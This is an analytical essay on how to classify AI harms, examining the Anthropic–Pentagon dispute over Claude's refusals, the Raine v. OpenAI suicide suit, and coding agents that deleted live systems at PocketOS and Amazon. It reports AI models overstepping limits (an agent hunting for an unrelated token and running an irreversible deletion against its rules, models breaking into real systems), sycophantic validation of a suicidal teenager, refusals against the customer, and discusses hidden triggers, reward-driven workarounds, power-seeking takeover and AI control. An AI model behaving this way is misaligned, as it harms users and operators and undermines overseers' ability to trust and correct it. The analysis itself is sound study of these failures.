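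The Pentagon worries that the model, as delivered, will refuse something important, and that Anthropic will change it later. These two technical risks call for different evidence. The California court found that a delivered model stays as it is, that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). The Pentagon will eventually need a newer model, which Anthropic will also have trained.

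Testing does not remove either risk, because ordinary tests could easily miss a hidden trigger like the one Betley and colleagues trained into a model. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Models from suppliers that accept every lawful use are just as much a black box, and those suppliers may also have trained in refusals that nobody has discovered yet. Anthropic had at least put its two bans in writing, so a commander could read them before an operation.

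Whether Claude's refusal counts as misaligned depends on whose intent the definitions use. If they use the developer's, a refusal that Anthropic wanted is correct behaviour. If they use the customer's, the refusal is misaligned, and Anthropic is an outsider who has turned the system against its owner. The refusals at the health agency were errors by both standards, because neither Anthropic nor the agency wanted them.

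### What the developers tell their models about refusing

Anthropic disables a few tasks, such as making biological weapons. For most others, it trains Claude to follow what it calls a constitution. The D.C. Circuit quotes co-founder Jared Kaplan describing it as a set of principles that includes weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Amodei has said the training works through high-level values and gives Claude a character. Claude's answer to an unusual request therefore depends on how it weighs these principles, and a request to monitor a whole population would involve several of them.

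OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives instructions more weight by default. Since its October 2026 revision, it has been based on faithfulness to human intent, and it treats an instruction as usually the clearest sign of what people value. It also asks models to minimize harm, and OpenAI sets firm boundaries that instructions can't override.

A legitimate customer's order probably carries more weight at the outset under OpenAI's document than under Anthropic's. But both companies set the outer limits themselves, and both rely on the model's judgement in cases the rules don't settle. Neither approach guarantees a military customer that the model will never refuse. OpenAI nevertheless announced an agreement with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon collapsed. Amodei dismissed that agreement's protections as "safety theater"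 in an internal memo that later leaked.

### Whether better alignment makes misuse easier

The Pentagon wanted a model that dependably does what its operator asks, and alignment research has helped make such models possible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this success has a downside. They consider a future AI system that surpasses humans in almost every mental ability and could dominate humanity if it tried. If misaligned, the system may take power for itself, because power is useful for almost any goal, but if it is aligned, whoever directs it gets that power instead.

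Some critics doubt that a misaligned system would seek so much power. A moderate amount might serve its goals just as well, and more specialized methods might serve them better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that seizing control would take a vastly superior system little effort. They add that more power would always help with an open-ended goal such as maximizing pleasure, and that the system could use specialized methods as well. Other critics expect such systems to act on competing habits instead of one consistent goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a system this capable would still be able to plan, and that training could also reward power-seeking habits.

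The strongest objection is that an aligned system would have nobody to harm if its goals reflected the interests of everyone who matters morally. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, so they call the problem a tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma. They doubt that it helps much in practice, because the techniques that align a system with everyone can later realign it with someone in particular. Anyone with enough access to fine-tune the model can use reinforcement learning from human feedback to do this. Representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity, can also be used to make a model less honest as well as more honest, for example.

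A sufficiently capable system might also resist misuse on its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers may only partly achieve this, and they ask who would want an assistant that resists instructions. The Pentagon, as a customer, has since indicated that it does not. Many safety researchers also want AI systems to accept correction from people, but whoever controls such a system can turn it to a new purpose.

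Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count developers among the possible misusers, including those acting under government pressure. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act shows that a government could apply such pressure in practice, even in a democracy, whatever one thinks of the Pentagon's purposes here.

They see several ways to soften the tradeoff:

- Robustness research makes a system's behaviour more stable without giving anyone finer control over its goals. The drawback is that a perfectly robust system would also be hard to redirect if its goals were bad.
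- AI control methods limit and monitor what a system can do even if its aims are bad. They could also use information about who is using it and how.
- Developers could build systems with limited goals, or systems that follow habits instead of making long-range plans. Such systems might be less inclined to seek power even if they were misaligned.
- Governance can often reduce both risks together, for example by slowing competition between developers, requiring outside risk assessments or making developers liable for harm.

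They also recommend checking customers' identities, which would not have helped here because the Pentagon's identity was already known. Outside risk assessments would be more useful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety evaluations to cover misuse by a model's designers and by people who have stolen its weights, as well as by users. Evaluators could also consider what an official customer might do with the model under lawful orders.

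Their argument is convincing about the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the effect is, and they accept that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they increase misuse. A weaker version of the argument applies to current models, because mass surveillance becomes more practical when a model follows instructions accurately across millions of records. But poor alignment would not make military AI safe for civilians, because a targeting system that misunderstands its operators can hit the wrong building.

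Surveillance or autonomous killing that broke Anthropic's bans would be misuse if it counts as harm, but with Anthropic's consent it would fit none of the four areas. Misuse safeguards would do little against a customer that runs the model on its own systems, and alignment research would not prevent harm that the developer had accepted. Only a law or a contract that the customer honors could prevent these uses. The recommendation to strike the school in Minab, if Maven made it, was a mistake if old imagery caused the error, and arguably misalignment if the system had the evidence and misread it. Robustness work would have had the best chance of preventing it, through tests on outdated and conflicting images and a separate check of each target against current images before anyone fired.

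## The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and blamed his misuse of the product. It relied on the terms that every ChatGPT user accepts, which rule out certain uses.

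### What the family alleges

Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, he was soon confiding in it about his anxiety and then his thoughts of suicide. The lawyers allege that it validated whatever he told it, drew him away from his family, and kept discussing suicide with him when it should have stopped. No court has yet tested these allegations.

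The family accuses OpenAI of defective design and of failing to warn users, and brings each accusation under both strict liability and negligence. A manufacturer is strictly liable for harm from a defective product however careful it was, whereas to prove negligence the family must show that OpenAI was careless. They also sue over unfair business practices, their own loss, and the losses Adam suffered before he died.

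The alleged defect is a set of features that GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, had at its launch in May 2024. It remembered personal details between conversations, imitated human empathy, prompted users to keep talking and tended to agree with them. The family's lawyers say OpenAI chose these features to make people depend on the product, and they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". The law firm Tyson & Mendes reads this as a denial that the death was an unforeseeable accident or caused by a jailbreak.

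The lawyers also allege that OpenAI loosened its safeguards twice. In 2022, ChatGPT refused to discuss self-harm. On May 8, 2024, OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and not to change the subject or quit the conversation, but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. On February 12, 2025, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, according to the complaint. The timing doesn't prove that the change caused the increase, because his distress was growing over the same months.

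Crisis counsellors every day follow instructions similar to the 2024 ones, which the lawyers call an unresolvable contradiction. The counsellors stay in the conversation without endorsing what the caller intends. Abruptly refusing to talk to a suicidal teenager can also do harm. The instructions were defensible as a policy for people but riskier for a model, because it had to weigh two norms against each other, which Millière thinks current models can't do reliably.

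### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI said that if the death could be attributed to any cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). Defendants routinely list every defence they might need, so the near-synonyms are less revealing than they look. But the terms have different legal consequences, and "unforeseeable" matters most.

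OpenAI pointed out that its terms forbid users to seek advice about suicide or self-harm, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT as their only source of factual information, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI also said Adam Raine got past its warnings by giving innocent reasons for his questions. It said he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)).

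Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the answer disturbing. He objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", Thubron reported.

OpenAI did not use the word "misuse" in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), a public statement it issued the same day. It expressed sympathy for the family and said the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

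The published counts establish little without the full transcripts. According to the original complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). ChatGPT's mentions could include sentences urging him to call a helpline, so the total is compatible with more than 100 referrals to help. A referral also helps less if the next answer undermines it.

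### Where the case stands in late 2026

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raine case with eleven other suits against OpenAI for joint management. His order, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. He also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over.

Judge Ethan Schulman now has the coordinated cases. At a July hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers told him that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August he appointed four lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). No trial date, settlement or ruling on the merits had been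 reported by early December.

Governments have brought similar claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight state attorneys general sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite the models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

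It is not yet certain whether a chatbot counts as a product for these purposes. In May 2025, a federal judge let claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over another teenager's death. The parties settled before a ruling on the merits, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as open. Teaching slides from George Mason University (2026) explain that if a chatbot is a product, its maker faces strict liability and possibly punitive damages.

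A California verdict against Meta and YouTube may help the families. In June 2026 the judge let it stand, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed a young user regardless of the content on the platform, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot, because its design produces the words.

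### How training on approval produces flattery

The family complains that the model agreed too readily, a behaviour known as sycophancy. Developers can produce it without intending to. They commonly train a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people slightly prefer agreement, this process can give the chatbot a very strong habit of agreeing.

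Suppose, using invented numbers, that people prefer an agreeable answer to a franker one 60 percent of the time. Those are odds of 1.5 to 1, so a standard reward model would score the agreeable answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In the ideal case, further training multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β), where β sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is about 58, and a chatbot that used to give the agreeable answer half the time would give it about 98 percent of the time.

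Approval is also a poor measure of what is good for someone. Someone who asks for a recipe can usually tell whether the answer helped, but a person in despair may welcome an answer that confirms the despair, and training on approval would reinforce that answer.

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in the same month Adam died. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. In an account published on May 2, OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its formal tests and user trials looked good. None of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy.

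That update can't have affected Adam, who died two weeks before its release, and the new reward doesn't explain how earlier versions of GPT-4o behaved. The episode is indirectly relevant because it shows that OpenAI's training could produce sycophancy in the same model family and that its release checks could miss it. If those checks didn't measure sycophancy in late April, they probably hadn't measured it in the versions Adam used either. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

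### A fault that the developer may have wanted

The sycophancy of the April update counts as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' test, because training caused it and OpenAI withdrew the update when it saw the result.

The Raine case is less clear because the family says OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to behave as it did. Their lawyers describe it as "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated Adam's most harmful thoughts. They don't claim OpenAI wanted him to die, so the harm was still against the developer's intent. But if OpenAI deliberately trained the model to validate users to keep them talking, it wanted the trait that caused the harm. The definitions don't say how to classify a case in which the developer wanted a trait but not its consequences. If the classification depends on whether the developer wanted the trait, the lawyers' argument implies that this isn't a case of misalignment.

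In product law, the same argument helps the family. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a cracked wheel on one bicycle. A design defect is present in every unit made as the maker planned, such as a bicycle frame too weak for ordinary roads. Misalignment resembles a manufacturing defect because it depends on a gap between what the developer wanted and what it got. The Raines claim a design defect, so they don't need to show such a gap.

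OpenAI's best evidence could also both help and hurt its defence. More than 100 referrals to help suggest that its safeguards often worked, which may persuade a jury, but they also suggest that the model had detected the danger. If it detected the danger and still gave harmful answers, the cause was in the model, much as in the jailbreaks where Zhao and colleagues found that a model detected harm but complied anyway. In some conversations, an innocent reason for the request might have misled the model, and only the transcripts can show which ones.

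"Misuse" is also an awkward word for what Adam did. The DeepMind definition doesn't exclude harm to the user, so a literal reading can include a suicidal teenager who asks for dangerous information. But Shah and colleagues designed their misuse safeguards for adversaries, and suspending a distressed child's account does not make the child safe.

Another suit over GPT-4o concerns a user who apparently intended no harm. In October 2026 the parents of a Seattle woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice led her to stop taking her medication before she died. City News Service reported that she had expressed concern at least 158 times and that ChatGPT sometimes reassured her instead of urging her to see a doctor. If that account is right, the model had a similar fault in both cases, though only Raine could have been misusing it.

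### Misuse that a maker should expect

Chairs are made for sitting, but chair makers know that people also stand on them to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective. American product law calls standing on a chair foreseeable misuse. Under California's standard jury instructions, a maker that pleads misuse as a complete defence must prove that the use was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse was therefore the sole cause of the harm.

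OpenAI will probably find it hard to prove that the misuse was unforeseeable. Its terms forbade people to use ChatGPT for self-harm, and it had given the model instructions for such conversations. Both strongly suggest that it foresaw this use. OpenAI could argue that it did not foresee a user who repeatedly got past its warnings. The state attorneys general reply in effect that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent, as Bernard and Hendrix report. The easier guardrails are to circumvent, the more their maker should expect users to do so.

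The terms may still help OpenAI against the claim that it failed to warn users, though few teenagers read terms of service. OpenAI's argument about causation looks stronger than the one about misuse. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and American courts have often treated it as an independent act for which nobody else is liable. They make exceptions, for example when a defendant's wrongdoing brought on an impulse that the person could not control. The family would have to show that ChatGPT contributed substantially to the death of someone who was already at risk.

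The European Union's AI Act contains a similar phrase, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The definition does not require bad intent. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse before selling the system, take steps to reduce them, and describe them in the instructions.

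In California, foreseeability affects who pays after someone has been hurt. The AI Act requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse before anyone is hurt, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general chatbot is not normally classed as high-risk. Any fines for breaking the Act go to public authorities, not to the victim's family.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, is a closer European counterpart to the Raine suit. It expressly treats software as a product. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective, and the directive's preamble mentions the foreseeable behaviour of children.

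### Who pays

OpenAI's accusation and the family's could both be true. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a driver was thrown from his car and killed when the door opened in a crash. His family blamed a defective latch. General Motors presented evidence that he had been drinking and had not used his shoulder harness or the door lock. The California Supreme Court held that a driver's own fault could reduce the damages even under strict liability, but that the manufacturer would still have to pay for its share.

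The main outcomes in a California case like the Raines' would be as follows.

| What the jury finds | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| No defect and no negligence by the maker | The family |
| A defect that caused the harm, and no fault by the user | The maker |
| A defect that caused the harm, and some fault by the user | The maker, less the user's share |
| A defect, but unforeseeable misuse was the sole cause | The family |

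If a jury set the damages at $10 million and Adam Raine's share of the fault at 20 percent, OpenAI would owe $8 million. Jurors would compare Adam, who was 16, with a reasonably careful person of the same age, knowledge and experience, so they might assign him little or no fault. They could also assign part of the fault to other people, which would reduce what OpenAI owed for non-economic losses, such as the loss of his love and companionship.

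The misuse defence applies differently when the user hurts somebody else. The Hindustan Times reports that the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT enabled the attack. Her husband never used ChatGPT in a way that could reduce the damages. If her allegations are true, the gunman misused ChatGPT, and the court would still have to decide whether OpenAI shares the responsibility.

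A jury can assign percentages of responsibility, whereas the DeepMind areas only show which descriptions fit a case. Recording the Raine case as misuse in an incident database would mean accepting half of a defence that no court has ruled on. The label would also suggest that the remedy is to control users, when the family is asking for changes to the product.

If the family's account is accurate, ChatGPT's harmful answers were misalignment under the DeepMind definitions, provided the model registered the danger and OpenAI did not endorse the tendency behind the answers. Read literally, the definitions also make the answers misuse, because Adam was seeking to harm himself, which OpenAI's terms forbade. If an innocent reason did mislead the model, the answers would be misuse only. Alignment research on sycophancy would address the model's tendency to validate harmful thoughts. A safeguard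 that brought in a trained person or alerted a parent when messages were flagged might have had the best chance of helping Adam, since his parents say that OpenAI's monitoring had already detected the danger.

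## Coding agents that deleted live systems at PocketOS and Amazon

ChatGPT could affect Adam Raine only through what it wrote to him. A coding agent also runs commands and changes files, so its errors can do damage before anyone sees them. Agents reportedly deleted live systems at Amazon in December 2025 and at PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. Nobody appears to have asked for either deletion or wanted to cause harm, so neither case is misuse. People still disagree about whether the agents or those who set them up were at fault.

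### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, it was using Anysphere's coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026).

The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that its login details were not the ones the system expected. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway, when it could have stopped and asked for the right login details.

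To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for other commands too. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions, and the API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation.

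The volume held PocketOS's live customer data, and Railway stored the backups in the same volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. At first, the newest backup he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

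Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

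Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project. He admits, however, that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Crane is partly right, because none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists for a customer's own scripts is limited to one kind of command, such as changing domains.

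### Kiro and "user error"

The Amazon case involved Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon uses and sells. In mid-December 2025, a service that shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud stopped working in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

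Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. Gizmodo reported in *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* that this time the system treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer using it, who had unusually broad permissions, so Kiro could go ahead without approval.

Amazon answered that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". It said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual change, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Amazon told CRN that Kiro asks for authorization by default (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

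Amazon is right that an agent without permission to delete the environment could not have deleted it. But the permission only made the deletion possible. If the Financial Times' sources are right, Kiro chose to delete the environment, though an engineer could have made the same choice. To show that the agent's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would have to compare how often people and agents with the same permissions delete live environments, and its statement doesn't include those figures.

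Both sides had reasons to favour their own version. Amazon sells Kiro and wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. The Financial Times' sources were anonymous, and some Amazon engineers reportedly preferred rival tools. After the interruption, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live systems. This fits its diagnosis, but a company that blamed the agent would probably have done the same.

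They also disagreed about whether there had been another incident. Amazon called the report of a second AI-related event in its cloud business "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. In March, journalists saw an internal Amazon document that had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. Fortune reported that someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that user error caused that one too. Anyone who counts AI incidents from companies' own reports will therefore miss some that other people would include.

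Such deletions have continued. In July, Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and backups restored only part of it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

### What the PocketOS agent could not have known

The harm at PocketOS depended on facts that nobody had told the agent. Crane himself didn't know the token could delete storage. The agent seems to have assumed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment, when it held live data. These facts are extrinsic reasons under Shah and colleagues' test, like the funeral the user never mentioned, so the deletion counts as a mistake.

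The token's scope is an odd excuse, though, because a careful engineer would not have sent the command whether or not they knew what the token was for. If the agent knew the token was for changing domains, it should have expected the deletion to fail, or at least wondered whether it was allowed to try. If the agent didn't know, it was using someone's credentials without knowing what they allowed.

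The agent could have asked Crane, checked which environments used the volume, or read Railway's documentation. The documentation already warned that the command "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". A Railway employee pointed this out in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a customer who had lost a volume on April 13.

The agent was wrong about the volume because it lacked a fact it could have looked up. That fact was in neither the model nor its training, so the definition, read literally, makes it extrinsic and the deletion a mistake. But the agent also acted before checking, and a habit of doing that is in the model and therefore intrinsic, which makes the deletion misalignment. Shah and colleagues' test works best when the harm depends on a single factor, but here at least two were necessary. PocketOS's customers would have kept their bookings if the volume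 had held only test data or if the agent had asked first.

### Acting without asking

Anthropic had noticed this tendency before the deletion. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic judged the model well aligned overall but reported an increase in some "misaligned behaviors", including "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". Another Anthropic report on the model mentioned "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

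Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example, adapted from the company's log of internal incidents, that closely resembles the beginning of the PocketOS case. An agent got a login error partway through a task and searched configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. PocketOS's own setup therefore can't fully explain why its agent searched for a token. In other incidents, agents deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction and tried to alter the structure of a live database.

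The habit may come from how developers train agents. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that use keys they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to finish difficult tasks. It suggests that this behavior has the same source as a more common fault, in which models try to appear successful and oversell incomplete work. It attributes that fault mainly to poor incentives in training, especially on tasks that are hard to grade.

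Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for a finished task and 0 for an unfinished one, regardless of any damage done along the way. When a login fails, an agent that stops to ask for help gets 0, because nobody is available to answer. An agent that looks for a way around the problem and succeeds half the time averages 0.5. Training will then strengthen the habit of working around obstacles, even though nobody told agents to take other people's tokens. Real training is more complicated, and nobody has shown that it produced the behaviour at PocketOS.

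Crane had given the agent written rules, which he says it broke. One was never to guess, phrased with an expletive. Another, from Cursor's standard instructions, was never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so the second rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a Railway volume. But any programmer would understand that someone who forbids deleting old versions of code also doesn't want to lose the live database.

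*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes the same gap between a request and its unspoken assumptions. If you ask a friend for coffee, they will not bring you a bag of raw beans or take a cup from a stranger. The paper notes that no major benchmark measures whether an AI system does what the user means, and it proposes one that would. At PocketOS, the agent may not have realized that the rule about git also applied to storage. It disobeyed only if it realized this and went ahead anyway.

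### The agent's confession

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had violated "every principle I was given". Crane calls this a confession and treats it as an admission "on the record, in writing". Live Science took the title of its article, *'I violated every principle I was given'*, from the agent's reply.

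The model's apology is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model generated a likely reply to Crane's question from the text of the session, which included its instructions and the commands it had run. That reply may not reflect the process that produced the earlier command. Another model given the same text could probably have written much the same apology. Sycophancy may also have shaped the reply, since Crane had good reason to be angry.

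Parts of the confession can still be checked. Crane says the rules it quotes are consistent with Cursor's and PocketOS's own, so the agent probably did have them. The confession also shows that the model could connect a rule about git with the deletion of storage once someone raised the matter, though by then it also had evidence of the damage. The agent's claim that it expected the deletion to affect only staging is harder to assess. The claim fits the facts, but the agent might equally not have considered which environment the volume belonged to.

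In July, Anthropic said several incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests were closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and said it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed.

Engineers could get better evidence by restarting the agent many times from just before the deletion and changing one thing each time, such as labelling the volume as live, stating what the token could do, or rewording the rule to cover storage. If the label alone stopped nearly all the deletions, missing information would be the main cause, but if the agent kept deleting the volume despite a clear label, the cause would lie in the model. Anthropic used this method on its own incidents, but neither Crane nor Railway reports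 having tried it.

### Which step gets the blame

Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. Both descriptions are accurate, because PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and the agent went looking for a token that nobody had told it to use.

| Step in the PocketOS deletion | Where it belongs | What would have prevented the harm |
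|---|---|---|
| PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file the agent could read | Operator error, outside the four areas | A narrower token, or one kept out of the agent's reach |
| The agent looked for a token instead of asking | Misalignment | Training that rewards stopping to ask |
| The agent took live storage for test storage | Mistake | Clear labels, or a check of which systems used the volume |
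| The agent sent the command without checking | Misalignment | Training that rewards checking, or required approval |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | Design fault at a supplier, outside the four areas | A delay with an undo button |

DeepMind's risk areas don't cover negligence or operator error, which is an error by the people who set up or supervise the system. This leaves out what Amazon calls "user error". Operator error isn't a structural risk, because one different choice could have prevented the loss.

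Anthropic uses a different list for its agents. In its account of auto mode, it distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve.
- An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges how much its action will affect, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test one.
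- In a prompt injection, an attacker redirects the agent.
- A misaligned model, in the usual case, pursues a goal of its own.

On this list, the PocketOS agent was overeager and made an honest mistake, but it was not misaligned, because it was still trying to complete its task. Yet Anthropic's system card had classed overly agentic behaviour as misaligned behaviour. The company evidently uses "misaligned" in both a narrow and a broad sense, and DeepMind's definition matches the broad one.

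The case for misalignment is weaker with Kiro. It got its permissions through the engineer, whereas the PocketOS agent had to search for a token. No report says that Kiro broke a written rule, or whether it had any indication that customers were using the environment.

### Why DeepMind sets mistakes aside

Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause much less severe harm than misuse or misalignment. By severe harm they mean harm to humanity as a whole, which is far worse than the loss of a booking database. They argue that mistakes involve no adversary, and that standard engineering practices such as testing should work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. Where attackers are a concern, defences that can stop them should also stop accidents. Shah and colleagues also expect more capable models, which companies are already working to build, to make fewer mistakes.

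The PocketOS incident supports much of this argument. A delay before deletion would have saved the data whether the agent was ignorant or reckless, and Railway added one within days, with no new research needed. If the token had only allowed changes to domains, neither the agent nor a thief could have used it to delete the data.

The argument assumes that people will do this engineering. Railway's undo button worked in the dashboard, which people use, but not in the API, where agents often work. Amazon's rule requiring two approvals did not apply when Kiro used an engineer's permissions. Abdelwahab says that agents strain the assumptions behind Railway's API because they act faster than people and their actions are less closely tied to what someone asked for. Some companies are adapting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company made automatic checks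 on risky actions the standard setting for several of its plans in August. It says the checks lead to fewer harmful actions than asking users to approve each step.

Shah and colleagues also describe how longer tasks could produce more mistakes. An agent that divides a large job into smaller problems may work on one of them without knowing the goals and limits of the whole job. Something like this may have happened at PocketOS. Deleting a volume can seem a reasonable way to clear a credential error if nothing else matters, but the rental companies needed the data on this one.

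DeepMind makes two exceptions, where it thinks a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. The first is scientific research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without recognizing the danger. DeepMind's example is mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), which an AI system might have created unaware of the danger if scientists had not already warned about it. The second is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition may lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. If outdated images led Maven to recommend the strike on the school in Minab, the strike was a mistake of this type, though far below DeepMind's threshold for severe harm.

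Competition affects civilian companies too. Crane complains that software companies are connecting agents to live systems faster than they are making those connections safe, and Amazon set its staff a target for using AI. A car-rental database has low stakes by DeepMind's standard, but managers of hospitals and power grids, where the stakes are much higher, may face similar pressure to save time and money.

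### When incompetence comes from misalignment

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* challenges the idea that more capable models will solve such problems. Its main example is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may have aimed badly, or it may have learned the wrong goal. If every soldier in its training data wore a hat and no civilian did, it might have learned to shoot people in hats. Better aim would make the drone safer in the first case, but more dangerous to any child in a hat in the second.

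The essay extends this argument to coding agents that delete important files. Such an agent is capable of leaving the files alone, but in training it learned to make software pass its tests, which is not always what the user wants. People who attribute the deletion to incompetence will also underestimate what the agent can do.

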